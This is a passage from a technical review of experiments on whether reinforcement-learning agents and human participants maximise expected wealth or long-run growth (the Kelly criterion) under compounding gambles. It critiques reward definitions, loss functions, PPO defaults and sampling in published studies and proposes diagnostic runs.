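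Along the rows, however, students with a clock chose the safer bet only 1.8 percentage points more often under multiplicative dynamics than under additive dynamics, a difference of about one standard error. Students without a clock chose it 4.8 points less often, the opposite of what growth maximisation predicts. They also chose the safer bet 59% of the time under additive dynamics, where they should have been indifferent if they were calculating expected values. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues made their comparisons within each dynamic because they considered risk hard to compare between the two.

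The reported uncertainty is probably too small as well. Each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is what roughly 1,400 independent choices would give. But those choices came from about 40 people per group, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Experimenters can easily make the same mistake with agents by counting rounds or episodes instead of independently trained networks.

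### The multi-period objection

The main criticism of the additive control concerns people who plan ahead. Doctor, Wakker and Wang objected that Meder and colleagues applied a static utility function to a sequence of choices, when dynamic programming would have been more appropriate. Collins discusses a version of this criticism by Adam Goldstein, who argued that a planner with one fixed utility function would also become less risk-averse under additive dynamics.

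In Collins's additive coin toss, a player either wins $50 or loses $40. With logarithmic utility, a person with $100 turns down a single toss, but someone with more than $200 accepts it. If many tosses remain, the person with $100 may accept the first one because they could become wealthy enough for later tosses to be attractive.

The effect is large enough to invalidate the control for trained agents. The table illustrates this with an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth in the additive version of the published gamble. The agent starts with 1 and expects to play safe in every round after the first, which guarantees it 0.2 per round. The table gives the loss probability at which it is indifferent in the first round.

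| Rounds M | Indifference point in the first round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.439 |
| 20 | 0.496 |
| 100 | 0.524 |

Under compounding, the same agent switches at 0.368 regardless of the number of rounds. In 20-round episodes, its switch point therefore moves from 0.368 to about 0.496 when the dynamics change, even though its utility function stays the same. A growth-rate maximiser's switch point moves similarly, from 0.368 to 0.533.

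The usual reply for the human experiments is that participants couldn't plan ahead in this way. Collins doubts that the objection applies to Meder and colleagues' experiment because participants never saw their wealth change between choices. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues add that their respondents did not know which bets were coming and so had little basis for planning. Hidden outcomes prevent people from adjusting to their results but not from anticipating gains, so Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' argument is stronger. Neither argument applies easily to Skjold and colleagues' replication, where wealth was visible throughout. The models they compared evaluate one choice at a time, so none represents a planner with fixed utility.

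An experimenter can test the objection directly on trained agents. Collins notes that, under additive dynamics, a loss would make a conventional utility maximiser more cautious but not a growth-rate maximiser. In the last round of the additive gamble, an agent with logarithmic utility switches at 0.25 if its wealth is 0.6 and at about 0.475 if its wealth is 3. A growth-rate maximiser switches at 0.533 in both cases. This test works only if the agent can see both its wealth and the number of rounds left.

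People also have money outside the laboratory. Collins observes that someone who maximised the growth of their total wealth would treat 1,000 kroner as a small sum and choose almost like a risk-neutral person on both days. The participants must have treated the experiment's money separately, and growth maximisation does not explain why. An artificial agent has no other wealth, so testing one avoids this confound.

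There is also a broader dispute about the theory behind the prediction. *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Ford and Kay, 2023) describes ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) contests Ford and Kay's view that the theory only covers situations without measurable uncertainty. The growth rate is certain over an infinite run, but after 100 rounds of the coin game, about 31% of players who stake the Kelly fraction finish with less than they started with. The dispute matters little for measuring agents, since p_T is the same under either justification.

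### Testing the policy outside its training

Final wealth is a poor test of which criterion an agent follows, because the choice of summary statistic favours one criterion over the other. Expected-value maximisers do best on mean wealth, and growth-rate maximisers do best on median wealth over long runs. An evaluation should report both, along with the share of runs that end below the safe result. In the earlier example of 20 rounds at p = 0.45, the risky policy's mean is seven times the safe result, but its median is only about a tenth of it. A published evaluation of PPO agents also shows that the mean can be badly misleading.

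Simulated means are also unreliable. The standard deviation of final wealth after those 20 risky rounds is about 4,400, so the average of 1,000 test runs has a standard error of nearly 140. Reducing that error to a tenth of the mean would take about 25,000 runs. Since the experimenter knows the probabilities, it is better to calculate the mean and median exactly for each frozen policy.

The next test uses levels of wealth that the agent rarely met in training. Under compounding, the action each criterion recommends doesn't depend on wealth, but a network may not have learned this. With the common ReLU units, each action's estimated value is a straight line in wealth beyond its last bend. At high wealth the agent therefore picks the action with the steeper line, whatever the network learned at a wealth of 1, and close to zero it picks the action with the larger constant term. Measuring the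 midpoint at wealths of 0.01, 1, 100 and 10,000 shows whether the agent has learned a rule about multipliers that holds beyond familiar amounts.

The effect of the number of rounds needs a similar test. A network whose only input is its wealth has no information about how many rounds remain, so a frozen policy trained on 20-round episodes should choose the same way at the same wealth whether the test lasts one round or 200. If its average behaviour changes in the longer test, that is because it has reached levels of wealth that were rare or absent in training. An agent that also receives the number of rounds left may choose differently at the same wealth, and the experimenter can compare those differences with the exact optimum for each horizon.

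A frozen network whose only input is its wealth can't distinguish an additive game from a compounding one, so making the same choices when the dynamics change would not show that it has a fixed aversion to risk. Skjold and colleagues' participants watched 135 wealth changes under each dynamic before they chose. A fair equivalent is to give the agent its recent outcomes as an input, train it on both dynamics, and test it on gambles with new multipliers. If its midpoint then follows p_T in compounding games and p_E in additive ones, it has learned to respond to how outcomes accumulate. Verbruggen and colleagues trained and tested their agents only on compounding gambles, so their results can't distinguish growth maximisation from a fixed logarithmic aversion to risk.

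## Results for agents choosing between a safe and a risky action

Verbruggen and colleagues ran the two-action experiment twice, first with agents that keep their estimates in a table and then with deep Q-networks. Both times, agents trained on single decisions switched to the safe action near p_E, the prediction for an expected-value maximiser. When agents faced the decision several times within each training episode, the switch moved towards p_T, the prediction for a growth-rate maximiser. The researchers conclude that agents learn to optimise growth through repetition. But repetition doesn't change which action has the highest expected reward, so the shift must come from how agents estimate returns. The published details are consistent with several possible causes.

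### Agents that keep a table

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis published the table-based results in 2025 in *Reinforcement learning in path-dependent, non-ergodic contexts* (*Proceedings of the Royal Society A*). All three co-wrote the later overview by Baumann and colleagues, which describes the design and the direction of the results. The overview doesn't give the multipliers, the number of repetitions or the measured indifference points, so readers can't tell from it how close the agents came to p_T.

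The simplest version is a multi-armed bandit, a task with several actions but only one state. The agent's table holds one number per action. In conventional training, the agent chooses once, sees the outcome and starts again. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained this way with "various update rules" maximise expected value perfectly. They don't list the rules, but Verbruggen and colleagues give SARSA, Q-learning and Monte Carlo as examples of traditional ones. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends and use the whole return.

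Each episode ends after one decision, so all three rules reduce to a running average of outcomes, and their agreement on p_E is a single result. The answer p_E is also correct for this task. An agent that starts every episode with a wealth of 1 and makes one choice gets the same data whether outcomes compound or add. Its policy does badly only when someone uses it for many rounds in a row.

In the repeated version, the environment updates the agent's wealth after each choice and returns the agent to the same state. The indifference point then shifts from p_E to around p_T.

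A second version gives each round its own state. According to Baumann and colleagues, agents still shift towards growth, but they take longer and need Monte Carlo updates over the whole trajectory. A short calculation suggests why, assuming the reward is the change in wealth and the state records only the round. After round 3, for example, the agent is in round 4 whichever action it took, so Q-learning and SARSA add the same future value to both actions on average. Only the immediate gains differ, and comparing them gives p_E for any number of rounds.

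Monte Carlo updates credit a first-round win with all later earnings on the larger wealth, so the estimate includes compounding. The average of those returns still favours the risky action up to p_E, but that average is much harder to learn. For the gamble with multipliers of 0.5, 2 and 1.2 and a loss probability of 0.45, about 36 risky plays are enough to tell the actions apart over a single round, but the same precision for final wealth takes about 330 episodes of 20 rounds. An agent that forgets old episodes faster than that will often rank the actions by their typical outcomes instead of their means.

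### The deep Q-network experiment

The 2026 experiment uses those multipliers, so p_E is 0.533 and p_T is 0.368. Each agent is a neural network that takes its current wealth as its only input and has one hidden layer of 16 units. Its two outputs are the estimated values of the safe and the risky action. The network has 66 parameters, including biases.

Each episode starts with a wealth of 1 and lasts M rounds. At first the agent chooses entirely at random. The share of random choices is then multiplied by 0.995 repeatedly until it reaches 5%, which takes about 600 reductions. Training runs for 10,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, and each condition has 40 agents.

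Verbruggen and colleagues write that, with one decision per episode, the policy "resembles a perfect expected-value optimiser". With more repetitions, the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid moves towards p_T. They describe this shift as quick and say it can take fewer repetitions than with tables.

The midpoints are plotted, but the text doesn't give their values or the values of M used. The exact midpoints matter because a midpoint of 0.40 would look close to p_T on most plots but corresponds to an isoelastic risk aversion of 0.8, whereas a growth-rate maximiser's is 1.

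Verbruggen and colleagues also conclude that a more complex architecture doesn't by itself make an agent maximise growth. The single-decision result is consistent with that, although a 66-parameter network is only slightly more complex than a table. A far larger network trained on single decisions should reach the same answer, because its data would contain no evidence that outcomes compound.

### What exactly is the reward?

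The reward these agents receive is unclear. The text calls the multiplier (0.5, 2 or 1.2) the reward and then multiplies wealth by it. The pseudocode lists the reward and the next wealth separately but does not define the reward. Elsewhere, the text says the agent's task is to optimise expected wealth, which suggests that the reward is measured in wealth.

If the reward is the change in wealth, it compounds, and the two criteria disagree at loss probabilities between 0.368 and 0.533, as intended. If the reward is the multiplier, it doesn't compound. At a loss probability of 0.45, 20 safe rounds then give a total reward of 24, and 20 risky rounds give 26.5 on average. The risky action also has a higher average reward over one long run, at 1.325 a round against 1.2. With the multiplier as the reward, both criteria predict a switch from the risky to the safe action at a loss probability of 0.533.

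An agent that played safe at 0.45 would then be doing badly at its assigned task. Its wealth would typically grow faster, but wealth would be only an input to the network, and the training signal would not reward its growth. A midpoint near p_T could only be a training error that happens to resemble growth maximisation. The paper does not link to code that would show which reading is correct. The rest of this section assumes the more favourable one, in which the reward is measured in wealth.

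### Do typical outcomes dominate?

Verbruggen and colleagues argue that the shift occurs because, with enough repetitions, typical outcomes "dominate the experiences available to an RL agent", so the agent learns from growth within a single run. They see it as an advantage that their approach does not change the reward or the objective, whereas other methods require knowing beforehand how outcomes accumulate.

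At a loss probability of 0.45, the expected wealth of an agent that always takes the risk is about 70 times its most likely wealth after 20 rounds, and more than a billion times after 100. Baumann and colleagues write that the expected value along each trajectory becomes more similar to the most likely value as episodes get longer, but this is wrong for the true expected value.

The statement can be true of an average over a limited number of episodes, which may miss the rare wins. The argument is about estimation, even though its proponents describe the result as agents learning to optimise growth. The sample also has to be severely short of rare wins. At a loss probability of 0.52, just below p_E, an average over 10,000 all-risky episodes of 20 rounds still exceeds the safe result about 96% of the time. Typical outcomes make up most of the sample, but a mean weights each outcome by its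 size. An agent that averaged that many episodes would switch very close to 0.533.

The argument fits Monte Carlo updates better than it fits the deep Q-network. A Monte Carlo agent learns from the return of a whole episode, which reflects all the compounding in it. The network learns from one round at a time, using the wealth before the choice, the action, the reward and the wealth afterwards. Its input doesn't include the number of rounds played or left. Later rounds affect an update only through the network's own estimate of the value of the next wealth level. If the estimates are accurate, they are proportional to wealth and the switch stays at p_E.

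A learner that averages well would shift only after many rounds, when typical outcomes crowd out the rare ones. A learner with a short memory, or one that estimates something close to a median, would shift after a few rounds. The network needs fewer repetitions than a tabular learner, so it may be worse at estimating means.

### What the single-decision agents rule out

The listed settings, including a learning rate of 0.8, batches of two and the Smooth L1 loss, make it plausible that the agents averaged rewards poorly. These settings could explain the shift, though perhaps not all of it.

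But the single-decision agents apparently trained with the same settings and still switched near p_E. A table-based agent with a learning rate of 0.8 could not have switched there. One loss would pull its estimate for the risky action below 1.2 and one win would lift it back above, so its preference would depend only on the latest outcome of that action. After a loss, it would try the risky action again only when exploring, in 2.5% of rounds. At any given moment late in training, half of such agents would prefer the safe action even at a loss probability of only 0.025.

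The reported result is far from that, so either the network averages over many more outcomes than expected from its learning rate, or the listed settings don't describe the single-decision runs. The hot stove effect, in which early losses lead an agent to avoid the risky action, should also have lowered the single-decision midpoint. A high learning rate or early losses could explain the shift only if repetition made their effects stronger.

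Repetition could do that by changing the wealth levels on which the network trains. In single-decision training, every choice starts from a wealth of 1, and a safe step adds 0.2. After 18 safe rounds, wealth is about 27, and the next safe step adds about 5. Errors of that size fall in the linear part of the Smooth L1 loss, but for one-round outcomes this lowers the indifference point only to 0.5, so another effect would have to contribute. Early bad luck is a reasonable candidate, because a few losses can more easily push down the risky action's estimate when errors are larger and more variable.

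The pseudocode suggests a further problem, because it updates the network once per episode, on two "recent transitions" from the stored rounds. If these are the two latest, an agent that plays safe for 20 rounds trains at wealths of about 27 and 32 and never at a wealth of 1. The text instead describes collecting several episodes before each update, which would give a broader mix of wealths. Under the pseudocode, raising M changes the wealth levels in the training data, but the total number of rounds used in updates stays at about 20,000.

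The measurement may change with M too. The pseudocode appears to record the share of safe choices over the stored rounds, which all have a wealth of 1 when M = 1 but cover a wide range of wealth when M = 20. Part of the reported shift could then reflect the wealth levels at which the agents were tested.

Finally, the value that the pseudocode adds after the last round would affect the two kinds of training differently. In single-decision training, the next wealth is 0.5, 1.2 or 2, and the network has never trained on these levels, so the added value is unreliable. With repetitions, the network does train on such levels, but each estimate is based on other estimates, so they can grow without limit. The actual code may handle the last round correctly, but if it doesn't, agents with one round and agents with several are solving quite different problems.

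### Runs that would identify the cause

Each of these explanations predicts a different response to a change in training. The table assumes 20-round episodes with a midpoint near 0.368 under the original settings.

| Possible cause | Run | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rare wins missing from the sample | Train for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 episodes | The midpoint rises towards 0.533 with more episodes |
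| Short memory | Use a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of several hundred rounds | The midpoint rises, and more episodes at the original settings don't help |
| Smooth L1 loss | Use squared error and keep everything else | The midpoint rises |
| Early bad luck | Show the agent the outcomes of both actions in every round | The midpoint rises |
| Unfamiliar wealth | Draw batches evenly from all rounds and test every agent at a wealth of 1 | The midpoints for different M move closer together |
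| Value added after the last round | Leave that value out | The midpoint rises |

Several causes may act together, so that no single change brings the midpoint all the way back. The experimenter should then start from the exact baseline described earlier and add the original settings back one at a time.

An ordinary computer can handle these runs, since one condition takes 88 million rounds (11 loss probabilities × 40 agents × 10,000 episodes × 20 rounds) and the network has only 66 parameters. The longer runs need more computing time, but the experimenter could limit them to two or three loss probabilities inside the diagnostic range.

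The 2026 paper also reports no additive control. Skjold and colleagues had one, which let them attribute the change in people's risk aversion to the dynamics. An additive run with 20 rounds would be especially useful for the networks. If wealth starts high enough that it can't reach zero, a midpoint well below 0.533 would mean that repetition makes these agents cautious even when nothing compounds.

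### Rare, severe losses

In this experiment, a loss halves the agent's wealth, and expected reward and long-run growth rate favour different actions when the probability of a loss is between 37% and 53%. Losses are frequent in this range, and the agent recovers from each with a single win. The experiment is a reasonable test of how agents handle compounding, but a poor model of a risky action that usually gives slightly more reward than the safe one and occasionally ruins the agent.

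In the published gamble, the Smooth L1 loss function makes an agent more cautious than an expected-value maximiser, but the same training could make it more reckless when losses are rare. In the earlier gamble where a loss destroys 95% of wealth, the indifference point of a Smooth L1 agent that learns from one-round outcomes rises from p_E at a wealth of 1 to 0.44 at a wealth of 10. An agent that wins 20 risky rounds in a row reaches a wealth of 6.7, so repetition would take it to levels of wealth where its indifference point is above p_E.

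The agents would also have little evidence to learn from. If an agent makes one decision per episode, exploration decays once per episode, and the agent takes the safe action when not exploring, it would take the risky action about 330 times in 10,000 episodes. At a loss probability of 0.03, which is within the diagnostic range, it would see about ten losses. With 20 rounds per episode it would see more losses, but if each update draws two rounds at random from the latest episode, each loss in that episode has a one-in-ten chance of being included.

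Baumann and colleagues motivate their overview with a loss of this kind, the destruction of the delivery robot, but they don't train an agent on it.

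## Results for agents choosing how much to stake

The two groups' staking experiments gave different results. Baumann and colleagues trained a PPO agent on the coin toss, and it learned a policy that typically loses almost everything. Verbruggen and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on a more generous bet and report stakes close to the Kelly fraction when an episode contains several rounds. All these agents received plain wealth as their reward, so in theory they should have staked everything.

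### PPO on the coin toss

Baumann and colleagues first posted their experiment in 2023 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They trained PPO on changes in wealth for 100,000 episodes, using the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, a standard software library. They then ran the trained policy 100 times, with each run starting from a wealth of 100 and lasting 1,000 tosses.

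Median final wealth was 0.00025 and mean final wealth was 115. Over a million runs of the same policy, the mean rose to about 48,010. The smaller test underestimated the mean because most of it comes from a few very lucky runs. A win that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 100 runs, but it appears about 100 times in a million.

Baumann and colleagues attribute the agent's risky stakes to rare, huge returns. Those returns don't explain why the agent lost much less than it would have by staking everything.

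### What stake did PPO learn?

The median gives a rough answer. A typical run of 1,000 tosses has 500 heads and 500 tails, so a constant stake f leads to a median final wealth of

100 × ((1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f))^500 = 100 × (1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²)^500

If this equals 0.00025, the expression in the last bracket is about 0.9745, so 0.2f² − 0.1f ≈ 0.0255 and the positive solution is f ≈ 0.69. Allowing for sampling error in a median of 100 runs, the constant stake would be between about 0.66 and 0.71. That range is far from both the Kelly fraction of 0.25 and the stake of 1 that maximises expected value. In their 2026 overview, Baumann and colleagues likewise say that PPO's policies are less harmful than always staking everything but still shrink wealth.

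But the two means don't fit a constant stake of 0.69. The next table compares the reported results with some artificial policies. Its last two columns estimate the typical result of a test of that size, which can be far below the true expected value.

| Policy | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth | Typical mean of 100 runs | Typical mean of a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stake of 0.25 | about 50,000 | 25 million | several million | about 20 million |
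| Constant stake of 0.69 | 0.00025 | 4 × 10^16 | tens of thousands | tens of billions |
| Constant stake of 1 | about 10^−21 | 1.5 × 10^23 | practically 0 | a few thousand |
| Everything in 24% of rounds, nothing in the rest | about 0.00025 | about 19 million | 100 to 200 | several hundred thousand |
| PPO as reported | 0.00025 | unknown | 115 | 48,010 |

If PPO had always staked 0.69, a mean as low as 115 over 100 runs would have been less than 3% likely, and a mean of 48,010 over a million runs would have been practically impossible. Its stake must therefore have varied, perhaps with wealth. For example, the agent may have staked less once it was rich.

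The stake may also have varied at random. By default, PPO in Stable-Baselines3 draws each action from a normal distribution and moves any draw outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If the distribution is wide, most stakes are exactly 0 or 1. The fourth row of the table shows an extreme case, which matches the reported median and comes much closer to both means than a constant stake does. Its average stake is about 0.24, almost exactly the Kelly fraction, although the agent never stakes that fraction.

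Baumann and colleagues do not say whether their agents' stakes in test runs were drawn at random from the policy's distribution or set to its centre, which can make a large difference. *Investing simulation*, a hobby project that trained PPO from the same library on another betting game, reports a median final capital of $698 without random draws. With them, the median was $0 and 57% of runs went bankrupt. A fixed Kelly stake of 20% gave about $750.

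If the coin-toss tests did draw the agent's stakes at random from its policy, the agent may have learned very little. An untrained policy in this library draws from a distribution centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With stakes limited to between 0 and 1, it would stake nothing in half of all rounds and everything in 16% of them, and its median wealth after 1,000 tosses would be about 0.003. The trained agent's median is about a tenth of that, which is a small difference given that staking everything in every round gives 10^−21. Rerunning the experiment's public code with the randomness off, and plotting the stake against wealth, would settle the question.

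One of the library's defaults could make this game hard to learn. The library standardises each action's advantage (how far the outcome beat the critic's estimate) within batches of 64 rounds, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the agent's wealth in one round is so large that the round's advantage dwarfs the other 63, a win in that round counts as about +7.9 and a loss as about −7.9, whatever their original sizes. The only reason to bet on this coin is that a win gains 50% and a loss loses 40%, and standardisation removes that difference in such a batch.

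### One policy or many?

What Baumann and colleagues call 100 agents are 100 test runs of a single trained policy. Testing that policy more times would give a more precise estimate of its performance, but finding out what PPO usually learns requires more training runs. Baumann and colleagues note that the numbers differ between training runs, but that agents trained on logarithmic rewards consistently did better in the typical run. They don't report how much the stakes or medians varied.

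In Baumann's experiments, the policy PPO learned depended on the training set-up. After training on 10,000 episodes of 100 tosses, the agent ended below its starting wealth in nine of ten test runs of 100 tosses, and in all ten when he extended the test to 1,000 tosses. After training on 1,000 episodes of 10,000 tosses, it had learned a policy that typically gained wealth.

A shortage of extremely lucky episodes is a plausible cause, but other things changed too. The second agent trained on a tenth as many episodes, each 100 times as long, and therefore on ten times as many tosses. It also spent much of its training at different levels of wealth. An agent that staked 0.69 throughout would typically have about 10^−54 left at the end of such an episode, and long before then its rewards would have become too small to learn from. An experimenter could isolate the effect of rare wins by keeping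 the episode length fixed and adding or removing only the luckiest episodes.

### Actor-critic agents with one stake per episode

Verbruggen and colleagues used the bet that triples the staked wealth on a win and leaves a fifth of it on a loss. An episode starts with a wealth of 10. The actor proposes one stake, the environment applies it in all M rounds, and the reward is final wealth minus initial wealth. The researchers trained 20 agents at each win probability for 100,000 episodes, with M set to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The actor and the critic each have one hidden layer of 32 units.

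This set-up avoids several problems with the group's deep Q-network experiment. The reward is clearly wealth, there is no discount factor, and the update doesn't use an estimate of a later state's value. The agent always sees the same wealth when it chooses, so an unfamiliar wealth level can't distort its choice. The testing is also clearer, because Verbruggen and colleagues switched off the actor's randomness before recording its stake.

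With one round per episode, the agents' stakes closely resembled the expected-value prediction of staking everything when the win probability q is above 0.286. Verbruggen and colleagues report "near-perfect alignment" with the Kelly fraction when rounds were repeated, even at fairly small M. They draw the same conclusion from the mean and median stakes of the 20 agents, so the Kelly-like curve is unlikely to result from averaging agents that each staked all or nothing.

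The mean squared error against the Kelly curve falls as M rises. Verbruggen and colleagues give the values in a figure legend and only the trend in the text. If the win probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an exact expected-value maximiser would have an error of 0.19, and an agent that always staked half its wealth would have an error of about 0.15. Only values well below 0.15 are therefore good evidence of Kelly-like behaviour.

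### Why near-Kelly stakes are surprising

The expected reward for a stake f is

10 × ((1 + f(2.8q − 0.8))^M − 1)

Whenever q is above 0.286, expected final wealth rises with f for every M, so following the exact gradient always raises the stake. At q = 0.5, the Kelly fraction is 0.375. With M = 20, an agent staking that fraction has an expected final wealth of about 579, compared with about 120,900 for one that stakes everything. The Kelly agent's expected reward is therefore less than half a percent of the maximum. However, its median final wealth is about 76, while that of the agent staking everything is 0.06.

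A possible cause at M = 20 is that agents see too few episodes with many wins. At a full stake and q = 0.5, episodes with at least 18 wins supply about 87% of the expected wealth but occur about once in 5,000 episodes. An agent that always staked everything would see about 20 of them in a training run of 100,000 episodes. The pseudocode updates the actor after every episode, and the Adam optimiser limits how far any single episode can move it, so an agent might drift back towards lower stakes between these rare episodes.

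A learner that averages over enough episodes can still detect the upward gradient. If the agent draws its stakes from a distribution around 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging over about 500 episodes would give an upward gradient of roughly twice its standard error. An experimenter could test whether rare wins and Adam are the cause by updating the actor with plain gradient descent on batches of several thousand episodes. If they are, the learned stakes should rise towards 1.

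Neither effect can explain a shift at small M. With two rounds at q = 0.5, a full stake gives an expected final wealth of 25.6, against 15.0 for the Kelly fraction, and the agent wins both rounds in a quarter of episodes. Even with five rounds, it wins every round in one of 32 episodes on average. These wins are common enough for Adam to average over them as usual, so the stakes should still approach 1. If the published curves are already close to Kelly at M = 2 or 5, the shift must have another cause.

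One possibility is that the learner responds to median final wealth instead of mean final wealth. If it stakes the same fraction of its wealth on every bet, more wins always mean more wealth, so median wealth is the wealth after the median number of wins. The stake that maximises median wealth is the Kelly fraction calculated from the median share of wins. Because the median number of wins is a whole number, the best stake rises in steps as the win probability increases.

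| Rounds M | Stakes that maximise median wealth as q rises | Mean squared error against the Kelly curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0, 0.375, 1 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.55, 0.9, 1 | 0.005 |
| 20 | steps of about 0.09 | below 0.001 |

Such a learner would appear to approach the Kelly curve quickly, although it never computes a growth rate. But its stakes would have plateaus. With two rounds, it would stake 0.375 at every win probability between 0.29 and 0.71, whereas a growth-rate maximiser's stake would rise steadily from about 0.01 to 0.74 over the same range. Plotting the learned stakes at closely spaced win probabilities would distinguish the two.

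The one-round results count against a pure version of this explanation. A learner that maximised median wealth over one round would start betting at q = 0.5 rather than 0.286. For the explanation to hold, the agents would have to learn something close to a mean from one round and something close to a median from several. Smooth L1 loss can have that effect on a value estimate, but the critic's loss shouldn't change which way the actor moves on average.

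The published code or settings may also differ from the description. The parameter table's caption describes the model as having a "Kelly objective", which presumably refers to the benchmark. If the agents were instead rewarded for logarithmic wealth, the result would be unremarkable, but they should then have learned the Kelly fraction from single rounds as well. The expected-value result at M = 1 is therefore good evidence that the reward was plain wealth, at least in those runs.

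### One agent for all win probabilities

Verbruggen and colleagues trained single agents across the whole range of win probabilities. As M rose, the median stakes moved towards the Kelly fraction, "within reasonable precision".

The scale of the rewards may be one reason this training was harder to stabilise. With 20 rounds at a full stake, expected final wealth is about 2,600 when the win probability is 0.4 and about 5 billion when it is 0.9. Unless the experimenter rescales the returns, episodes with good odds will dominate the updates to weights that also determine the stakes at poor odds.

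Verbruggen and colleagues describe the curves at low M as an expected-value strategy that underestimates the optimal bet. This description is inconsistent, because an expected-value maximiser stakes more than the Kelly fraction at every win probability between 0.286 and 0.857, and the same amount elsewhere. A curve below the Kelly fraction means either extra caution or unfinished training. Some of the later improvement could then come from agents learning to bet more, whereas repetition is supposed to teach them to bet less.

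### Repeated rounds on the coin toss

In their 2026 overview, written with the Brussels group, Baumann and colleagues apply repeated-round training to the original coin toss. An actor-critic agent again learns from several rounds per episode. They report that it did better than the ordinary PPO agent in two evaluations. In the first, they applied the stake the trained policy predicted to every toss, ignoring later changes in wealth. In the second, they fed the agent's current wealth, rescaled, back into the network before each toss, so the stake could change.

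Better performance doesn't show that the agent found the Kelly fraction, because any constant stake between 0 and 0.5 makes wealth grow over a long run of this game. Stakes of 0.1 and 0.4 have the same growth rate, since growth falls equally on either side of 0.25. After 1,000 tosses, both give a median wealth of about 5,400. The overview shows wealth paths but not the learned stakes, which would have been more informative.

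Feeding wealth back into the network is the more realistic test, because a deployed agent's wealth would change, but the results are harder to interpret. If training followed the Brussels portfolio algorithm, the actor was trained only at the starting wealth, so its stakes at other wealth levels depend on how the network extrapolates. The comparison with PPO changes both the learning algorithm and the number of rounds, so a fair control would train the same actor-critic agent with M = 1.

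### Evidence from other groups

No study outside the two groups appears to have trained agents on plain compounding wealth and compared their stakes with the Kelly fraction. The closest studies use a different reward or goal.

In *Evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Portfolio Optimisation*, Lu (2023) trained several algorithms on simulated asset prices with logarithmic utility as the objective, so the Kelly solution was correct when there were no trading costs. DDPG, TD3 and SAC performed poorly because noisy rewards kept them from learning accurate action values. Agents can therefore miss the Kelly fraction even when their reward favours it, so PPO's failure to learn it when rewarded with plain wealth isn't by itself evidence that PPO maximises expected value.

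*Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) uses deep Q-learning to choose bet sizes when wealth must reach a target by a deadline. In an exact calculation with three possible bet sizes, the best policy is to bet the Kelly fraction when on schedule, half of it when ahead, and everything when behind. An experimenter who looked only at the middle of the wealth range would mistake this policy for growth maximisation.

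A cap on winnings can also make it hard to tell whether an agent is maximising expected reward or growth rate. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* calculates optimal play exactly for a game of 300 even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning, with a starting wealth of $25 and a cap of $250. Without the cap, an agent maximising expected winnings would stake everything on each bet, but with it, that agent earns on average only $6.60 more than one following a modified Kelly rule.

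Bets with poor odds don't help distinguish the two objectives either. In *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (2026), the player loses slightly on average, and the optimiser correctly picks the smallest permitted bet, as a growth-rate maximiser would.

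## Rewarding growth directly and whether it is an improvement

The agents in the two groups' experiments were trained with wealth itself as the reward, so an agent that misses the Kelly fraction may have the wrong objective or an algorithm that can't find that fraction. Training the same algorithm on a reward that favours growth helps to distinguish these two explanations.

### PPO with a logarithmic reward

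Baumann and colleagues ran this comparison on the coin toss. They rewarded the change in the logarithm of wealth instead of the change in wealth, kept PPO's default settings, and again ran the trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses. The next table adds estimates of the constant stakes that would produce such results.

| Reward | Median of 100 runs | Mean of 100 runs | Closest constant stake |
|---|---|---|---|
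| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 | None fits |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 | About 0.10 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 | Roughly 0.17 to 0.2 |
| None (Kelly fraction, calculated) | About 50,000 | Typically several million | 0.25 |

The agent with the logarithmic reward did far better than the first one, but it didn't find the Kelly fraction. The median of 100 Kelly runs would fall between about 21,000 and 119,000 in 95% of tests, but the agent's median was 5,645. A constant stake of either 0.10 or 0.40 would produce that median. At 0.40, the mean of 100 runs would typically be in the tens of millions. At 0.10, the expected final wealth is about 16,000, almost exactly the mean that Baumann and colleagues report. The agent therefore probably staked too little, and it achieved about 65% of the highest possible growth rate.

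In some training runs the agent got stuck at a stake of zero, possibly because of how the library handles stakes. It replaces negative draws with zero, so once nearly all draws are negative, every action earns the same reward and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

The logarithm lowers the best stake from 1 to 0.25, but it also makes the reward for a win the same at every level of wealth, which removes the enormous rewards that may have made the original game hard to learn. A third agent, rewarded with the percentage change in its wealth, would separate these effects. Its rewards would have the same scale whether it was rich or poor, but a full stake would still be best, because the expected change is 5% of the stake on every toss. If that agent learned to stake nearly everything, the experimenter could attribute the logarithmic agent's caution to its objective.

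The two-action design needs the same comparison, because without it an experimenter could mistake a fault in the training for expected-value maximisation. With a logarithmic reward, a competent agent should switch to the safe action at p_T even when it makes only one decision per episode. In the published gamble (l = 0.5, w = 2, s = 1.2), the Smooth L1 loss would not change this, because near p_T every error is smaller than 1. In the severe-loss gamble (l = 0.05, w = 1.1, s = 1.02), the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the error after a losing round exceeds 1 and Smooth L1 gives it too little weight. An agent that learned from one-round outcomes would then be indifferent at a loss probability of about 0.070, which is close to the expected-value prediction of 0.076 and far from the growth prediction of 0.024.

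If the agent can lose all its wealth, the logarithm of its final wealth can be minus infinity, so the designer has to choose a floor. The floor then determines how cautious the agent becomes, because it replaces the loss multiplier l.

### Learning the transformation from data

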